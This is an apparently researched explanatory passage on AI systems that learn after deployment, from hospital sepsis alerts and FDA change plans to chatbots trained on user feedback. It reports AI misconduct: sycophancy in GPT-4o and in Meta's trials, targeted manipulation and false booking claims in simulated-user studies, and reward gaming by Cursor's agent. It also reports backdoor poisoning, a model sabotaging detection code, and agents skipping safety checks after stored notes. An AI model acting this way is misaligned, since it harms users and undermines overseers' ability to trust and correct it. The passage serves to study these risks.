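Hospitals can record which alerts doctors acted on and what treatment followed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients affected by predictions. Tracking does patients little harm, although it takes staff time and creates a record that managers could use against doctors who ignore alerts. It also may not be enough, because when Vaid and colleagues tried either giving the retrained model this information or removing the affected patients from its training data, neither method fully restored the lost specificity.

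Removing patients from the updates worked better against the loop that Adam and colleagues studied. Dropping every newly flagged patient did almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify. But the model then learns nothing new about the patients it flags as most at risk. If a new treatment or virus changes their risk, its estimates for them will stay out of date.

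A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random group of patients to see what happens without them. In the sepsis example, suppose it does this for 10% of patients. Out of every 1,000 patients, this group would include 20 whom the model would have flagged. Eight of them would develop sepsis, and treatment would have prevented 4 of those cases. Twenty patients are too few for a reliable estimate. To measure the 40% risk among flagged patients to within 7 percentage points, the hospital would need about 10,000 patients in total, and 40 of them would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented.

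Such a trial is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the alerts help, as was arguably the case with Epic's first model. Once a trial has shown that the alerts work, withholding them is much harder to justify. Adam and colleagues also doubt that doctors would trust a system that randomly gave different answers for similar patients.

A hospital can test a new model silently, in shadow mode, before launch without taking alerts away from anyone, but only if it doesn't already use a similar model. Wong and colleagues write that silent testing of both Epic versions would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

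Researchers can try to estimate the risk without treatment by applying causal modelling to existing records, so no patient has to go without an alert. They might compare treated flagged patients with similar untreated ones. This works only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. Suppose doctors treat 100 of the 200 flagged patients and leave the 100 who look healthiest untreated, and 25 of those untreated patients develop sepsis. If the records don't include how healthy patients looked, researchers will estimate a 25% risk for the whole group, when the true risk without treatment is 40%. Patients bear the consequences of this error, and researchers cannot detect it from the same records.

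### An algorithm that learned during a health trial

Random withholding is easier to justify when people only miss a reminder to brush their teeth. Oralytics, a programme for people at risk of dental disease, gave each participant an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. An online RL algorithm, which learns while in use, decided when the app sent a prompt. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the planned messages, which included feedback on brushing, dental advice and the chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity.

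The algorithm was a form of contextual bandit, which chooses an action to suit the situation and learns from the result. It used a method called Thompson sampling:

1. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for how much a prompt would improve brushing in the current situation.
2. It draws one value at random from this range, with likelier values coming up more often.
3. In the simplest version, it sends a prompt if the drawn value is positive.
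4. It compares the brushing that follows with its estimate and updates the range.

Like upper confidence bounds, the algorithm explores less as evidence accumulates. It had to explore because the designers' earlier data came from 32 people who had received no messages, so those data could not show whether messages worked.

The design also avoids the problem in the sepsis example. A sepsis model learns how often flagged patients fall ill, so when its warnings help prevent illness, they look less necessary. Oralytics learned how much difference a prompt makes by comparing occasions with and without one, so better brushing after a prompt counted in favour of sending another.

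*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team ran a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial began that autumn and involved 70 people for 70 days each. The 2022 plan called for two decisions a day for each person, which would total 9,800. About five people started every two weeks, so the team could find problems before most participants had joined.

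An automatic system monitored the algorithm during the trial. This matters in online learning because a technical fault can corrupt what the algorithm learns. For example, if a toothbrush lost its connection and the software counted the missing data as missed brushing, the algorithm could wrongly learn that a prompt had failed. Sending no prompt is also a safe fallback, since the participant can still brush as usual.

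*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes how, after the trial, researchers used its data to re-examine their design decisions and investigate how the algorithm had behaved. The trial shows that an algorithm can learn online under the supervision of a registered clinical trial, but it is weak evidence for letting an algorithm adjust drug doses, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

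### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a model that needs retraining every few months, so Congress passed a law in 2022 that lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

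A plan has three parts, which a maker of sepsis software might fill in as follows:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining the model every year on each hospital's recent records.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install the update. It includes pass marks, for example that the new version must catch at least 80% of cases.
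- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Both automatic and manual updates can qualify. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, for instance by installing a version that failed its tests, it will probably need new permission. Selling the device without that permission can lead to seizure or a court order. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users on the label that updates may change how the device performs.

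Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the existing one as it was when the FDA reviewed it, before any changes were made under the plan.

The current text is the August 2025 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations*, which keeps the same three parts. It is guidance, so manufacturers may propose other ways to meet the law. By the end of 2024, the FDA had reviewed applications with such plans, most of them for machine learning devices. But approval of a plan does not show that the later updates helped patients. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* also argues that academic medicine has no systematic science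 of retraining, so manufacturers have little research to guide them in writing a plan.

A plan can also fail to catch the fault in the sepsis example. The FDA recommends testing on data that is independent of the training data and generally comes from other hospitals, which helps to expose shortcuts such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays. But if doctors at those hospitals act on the same alerts, the cases they prevent will be missing from the test data too. A retrained model that puts the flagged patients' risk at 20% would match that data, even though their risk without an alert is still 40%. To catch this, the protocol would have to require information on which patients doctors treated because of an alert, or a comparison with patients who had no alert.

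## What does a model learn when its users supply the reward?

Doctors write hospital records to treat patients, not to train software, so the records can mislead a model by accident. A chatbot's users can influence its training more directly, because the developer can turn their reactions into the reward signal. Users often react well to better answers, but they can also react well to flattery or to false claims they cannot check.

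### From a click to a reward

Some user reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Developers infer others from behaviour. For example, the developer of a coding assistant can count an edit as a success if the programmer keeps it, or as a failure if her next message is a complaint.

Most answers get no explicit reaction, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would have reacted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta did this with "love" reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

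1. The team collected a million conversations and labelled each by whether the last answer had received a heart. It raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model had enough examples to learn from.
2. It trained the reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation and the answer.
3. The chat model then wrote four answers to each request, the reward model scored them, and training made the chat model more likely to produce the best one.

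The reward model can score any answer, including one that no user has seen. But users give hearts in separate conversations and don't compare two answers to the same question, so it is hard to tell whether a user liked the answer or was in a good mood. Still, in a small experiment on public data, a reward model trained on separate labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on direct comparisons.

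User feedback costs the developer almost nothing and comes from people with real tasks. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who rate answers under written guidelines, may not share those people's priorities. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that AI judges miss. However, a trained annotator can check a fact before rating an answer, while a user may press the heart because the answer was kind. Some users also give false feedback on purpose, but honest feedback alone can cause many problems.

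### When approval outweighs quality

Developers usually combine user approval with other scores, such as an annotator's view of quality. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is the weight on approval, then

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
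|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher when approval counts for more than quality. Training reinforces whichever answer scores higher, so a small change in the weight w near 0.5 can reverse what the model learns, even though neither answer has changed.

Several small changes can together have the same effect even when none of them would alone. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and the developer adds a thumbs-up score with a weight of 0.6. The honest answer still scores higher, by 1.20 to 1.08. If the developer then adds another signal that has the same weight and favours agreeable answers just as much, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.56 to 1.50. A team that tested each addition separately would have found no problem with either.

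### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

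OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Results were generally good in tests on stored questions and in A/B tests, where OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for before release. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

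By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were weak evidence because such tests at OpenAI measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between answers, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on these measures whether its answers are better or only more flattering. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because they did not depend on the signal OpenAI had added to training.

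OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. To the extent that it did, the harm came from learning, since the previous version had behaved better.

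Replacing users with paid raters does not eliminate sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training Claude 2 harder to score well on a model of human preferences increased some forms of sycophancy.

Sycophancy is still common in newer models, and a test can easily miss it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models' answers in the chat window with their answers through the programming interface (API) that developers use. On moral questions, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic about 45% of the time in the chat window but only 20% through the API. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also more sycophantic in the chat window, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more sycophantic through the API (82% versus about 43%). The comparison doesn't establish whether user feedback caused any of this, but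 a team that tested only through the API would have misjudged how sycophantic all four models were in the chat window.

### Meta's test with hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user approval better than the GPT-4o case does. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million requests.

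| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users reacted more warmly to the trained models, but hearts remained rare. The number of hearts per million answers rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 for one model and 1,280 for the other. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% range of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

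The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the chat model then learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed gibberish. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

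The reward model predicted users' hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal with a heart.

Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Each increase of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. However, this compares different people, and cheerful users may both give more hearts and stay longer, so a chatbot that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more users. Han and colleagues suspect that the goodbye habit could reduce long-term use. They suggest counting a predicted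 heart only if the answer also scores well on helpfulness.

Another Meta team gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in RL.

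The twelfth version still did worse in live use, where the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The new version had learned to score well on one reward model rather than to appeal to people in general, partly by using a lot of emoji. The team now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. This protects the team from optimizing for a faulty prediction of engagement. But the team's goal was still engagement, so the warning might not catch a model that keeps people talking in ways that are bad for them.

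### Manipulation of simulated users

Superfluous goodbyes are annoying but harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether the same kind of training could teach a model to do serious harm. They used simulated users, because exposing real people to such a model would be unethical as well as costly. They chose four settings in which they expected problems:

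| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
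| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training was a simulated form of rapid retraining:

1. A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a user and a problem.
2. The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered. It was a small model that had already been through safety training.
3. Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10.
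4. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations stood in for thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth for thumbs-down clicks.
5. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization made answers from the first group more likely and answers from the second less likely. Unlike methods that need two answers to the same question, it can learn from separate good and bad examples, which is what real users provide.
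6. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it was already rather sycophantic about politics and sometimes gave poor advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy, the trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid detection. In the booking setting, it asked a user whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

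Most people seeking help with a gambling problem would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, while the others rated sound advice higher. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. This behaviour earns the most reward because each group gets the answers it rates highly.

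A profile that labels someone gullible makes gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried less obvious clues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to tell users apart by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who would never have rewarded the harmful answers.

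Two remedies worked only partly. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The other remedy was a second language model that filtered out harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, and they often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed this subtler deception even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still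 learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose a chatbot's answers have an average quality of 0.9. Training then lowers the quality to 0.1 for 2% of users and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The new average is

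0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884

A drop from 0.9 to 0.884 could easily be mistaken for chance variation, and average user satisfaction would rise at the same time. When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Reading a random sample of conversations is not much safer. If each conversation has a 2% chance of involving a gameable user, the chance that 100 conversations include none is

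0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

An auditor would therefore miss all the affected users about 13% of the time, and would typically find only two. The auditor would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. The auditor also has to recognise the harm, which is easy when a chatbot recommends drugs but not when it raises a doubt about the weather. A developer can do better by oversampling the people and topics most at risk, if it knows which they are.

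### What the simulation leaves open

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated situations were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real product.

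The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas Meta's real users put a heart on one message in a thousand. If 2% of users are gameable and react at that rate, a million answers would get only about 20 hearts from them. That may be too few for a model to learn to treat them differently, although a service that sends a billion answers would collect about 20,000.

Later evidence from real users supports one part of the argument. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a random audit of 100 conversations would find none at least 90% of the time.

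In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users had the chatbot write whole romantic messages, which some later regretted sending. So people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. However, the study was not a training experiment, and the people who rate conversations may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings might reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

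Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the training caused the chatbots' behavior. Meta's live tests measured effects across all users and types of conversation, not on the most vulnerable people. No one has yet shown that a system trained on real clicks would learn to single them out.

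### Cursor's five-hour loop

Feedback from programmers ought to be more reliable, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Cursor uses this feedback to retrain its coding agent, Composer, in five-hour rounds. Each round draws on billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and the company releases the new checkpoint only if automated tests find no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues warn that a slower loop, with data from older checkpoints, would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

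In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, the written instructions it sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example leaves the score unchanged. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting broken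 calls as failures.

The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a question to the user could not. Composer began asking for clarification instead of attempting difficult edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the share of answers with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

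### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will complain if the model cheats, and their complaints serve as bug reports.

This is convincing when the user can see the failure. If an agent makes a test pass without fixing the program, a simulator that checks only the test will reward it, but the programmer will soon find that her program still doesn't work. Other failures are harder to notice:

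| Failure | What the user sees at first | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | An error message | Bad |
| A coding assistant turns off certificate checks | Fewer annoying errors | Good |
| A chatbot falsely reports a successful booking | A confirmation | Good, until the day of travel |
| A chatbot encourages a gambler | Support for what he wants to do | Good |

Only the first failure produces a useful bug report. An insecure edit may remain in a company's code for years, and under Cursor's measure that would count as a success. The gambler can read the chatbot's whole answer and still approve of it, so even a visible failure goes unreported unless the user recognises it as a failure.

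Complaints also don't help if the developer's software ignores them. A user whose agent sent a broken tool call got nothing useful and may have been annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example. In both of Cursor's cases, engineers had to find and fix the flaw in the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher score means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, and neither Cursor's reward nor OpenAI's met it.

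One remedy is to wait for better evidence before giving the reward. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, also blames sycophancy on rewards for short-term approval. But Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from a single answer. They can also mislead, since a gambler who returns every day for encouragement looks the same as a satisfied user.

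Waiting to see an edit's later effects also conflicts with rapid retraining. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, which users will judge once they are finished. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours and waited a month to see whether an edit caused a security problem, the evidence would come from a model 144 versions old.

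## Can experience in the field undo a model's safety training?

Before release, developers train chatbots and agents to refuse harmful requests and to check with the user before taking risky actions. Experience after release can weaken both habits. Hostile users sometimes weaken them on purpose, but ordinary work can weaken them too, even in an agent whose weights never change.

### Tay and "repeat after me"

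Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, saying it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users of the message board 4chan encouraged one another to flood it with racist and misogynistic messages, and Tay was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

Many of the tweets often cited to show that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racism from its users are not evidence of learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the worst tweets were copies. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay repeated the text that followed. Anyone could make it post anything this way, even if it had never learned from a conversation.

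Tay wrote other offensive tweets unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". A report in the AI Incident Database treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. That is possible, but Tay could also have combined phrases from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Tay also didn't pick up consistent opinions. Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now".

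Without comparing the version Microsoft released with the one it shut down, outsiders can't tell how much of the harm came from learning and how much from a careless feature and weak filters.

### BlenderBot 3 and unreliable teachers

Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States in August 2022, partly to collect conversations it could learn from. Users could rate answers and say what was wrong with bad ones, such as being rude or off-topic. Meta stored this feedback for later training instead of updating the model's weights during conversations, so its researchers had time to filter out data that could teach the model bad behavior.

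Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, journalists got it to repeat antisemitic stereotypes and the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Insufficient training caused this harm, not trolls teaching the model. Its weights had not changed, so the answers came from its original training or from web pages it had searched.

Meta's researchers also tested ways to learn from a mixture of helpful and hostile users. They found that judging a user by all of his or her feedback generally worked better than judging each piece separately. Suppose 10% of users are trolls, and a trusted model disagrees with 10% of honest users' ratings and 70% of trolls' ratings. After one disagreement, the chance that the user is a troll is

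0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.44

A developer who banned people after one disagreement would therefore ban more honest users than trolls. After three disagreements in a row, the chance is

0.1 × 0.7³ / (0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.97

A patient troll can get around this method by rating honestly most of the time. The method may also discount ratings from honest users whose views differ from the trusted model's, and it can't correct for users who sincerely reward flattery.

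### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a system's training data to make the system worse in general or to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue. Backdoors are harder to find because the system behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the cue.

Attackers can poison laboratory data too, for instance by publishing web pages that developers later collect. But a system trained in the field learns from anyone who can use it, and an attacker can use the updated version to check whether the poisoning worked. Rapid retraining lets the attacker check sooner and gives the developer less time to inspect the data.

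Even many honest users may not dilute a poisoning attack enough to stop it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes. The number of poisoned documents they needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew.

### How ordinary training weakens refusals

Harmless data can also damage safety training, through the catastrophic forgetting described in the first section. The weights that make a model refuse a harmful request also help it write code and answer questions, so training that improves another skill can weaken its refusals.

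A simplified calculation shows how small changes add up. Give the model a refusal score, s, for a certain harmful request, so that

chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

One small training step on an ordinary task changes the score by about −ηc, where η is the size of the step and c measures how much less likely a refusal becomes when the weights change to improve performance on the task. If the task and the refusal depend on entirely different weights, c is zero. If c is negative, the training strengthens the refusal.

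Suppose s starts at 4, so the model refuses 98% of the time, and each step lowers s by 0.003. After 1,000 steps, s is 1 and the model refuses only 73% of the time. The training algorithm doesn't prevent this, because it measures errors only on its training examples. If none of them is a harmful request, the drop in refusals doesn't count as an error.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023 by fine-tuning (further training) two finished models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed 32% of them, up from about 5% before fine-tuning, and Llama 2, a small model from Meta, obeyed 16%, up from under 1%. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals far more, but these results showed that a customer could weaken them without meaning to.

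Shuai Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models also tended to become less safe when trained on tasks and answers they had generated themselves.

Safety training can also weaken a model's skills. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The model became safer, but its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%, because it largely stopped using its tools. Developers can mix safety examples into each update or limit how much it changes the weights, but they have to measure how much skill the model loses as a result.

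Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Outside researchers can retrain a model only if its weights are public or its developer sells fine-tuning, so they cannot repeat these experiments on most of the strongest models of 2026.

### When a narrow fault spreads

A model can lose good behaviour through forgetting. Training it on examples of a narrow fault can also produce new bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

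Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions chosen to reveal the problem, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The original model gave no such answers.

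The insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users had asked for it for a computer security class, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that secretly harming a user fits a generally malicious character, while helping a teacher does not, and that the original training strengthened this character along with the tendency to write insecure code.

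A model can also pick up the initial fault through reinforcement learning. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real training environments where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken that code in about 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

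These results are relevant to the coding assistant in the first section, which learned to turn off certificate checks because programmers accepted such suggestions. Like Betley's model, it learned to give people insecure code they hadn't asked for. But insecure code would be only a small part of a real assistant's training data, while it made up all of Betley's. Cursor's agent learned to send broken tool calls, and nobody has reported that this made it worse in unrelated ways.

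### Experience that encourages action

An agent that learns by keeping notes leaves its weights unchanged, so new learning can't overwrite what they hold. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent also continues to follow its safety training. They gave agents built on seven models harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Software condensed the agents' experience into short entries, such as a procedure for completing an order, and added the three most relevant entries to the input for each new step. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

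The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that four of the models carried out, before and after they had stored experience.

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
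| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three benchmarks. In a separate experiment in which agents kept adding entries as they worked, the rate rose early and did not return to its original level, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

Longer inputs can make models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful tasks in BrowserART, compared with 37% originally and 51% with the stored experience. The increase therefore came mainly from the content of the entries rather than their length. Adding more entries at a time made GPT-4o even less safe.

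Zhao and colleagues also read cases in which an agent acted safely without stored experience and unsafely with it. The stored entries mostly explained how to get things done and contained little about when to stop. Instructions for lighting a stove are harmless in a cooking task but dangerous when an agent is asked to start a fire.

In some cases, the entries only helped the agent produce output in the right format, which accounted for 39% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests. The agent had seemed safe in those cases partly because it was failing at the task, so the experience made it more capable but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

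Adding records of refused requests to the memory kept GPT-4o from becoming much less safe, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks. Like the fine-tuned Qwen model, it had become too cautious.

### How a small permission becomes a general rule

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested newer models and a different kind of harm. It gave agents legitimate requests that contained a hidden problem and recorded whether the agents checked before acting.

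In the main experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent was given this note and one of 300 high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of cases and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks.

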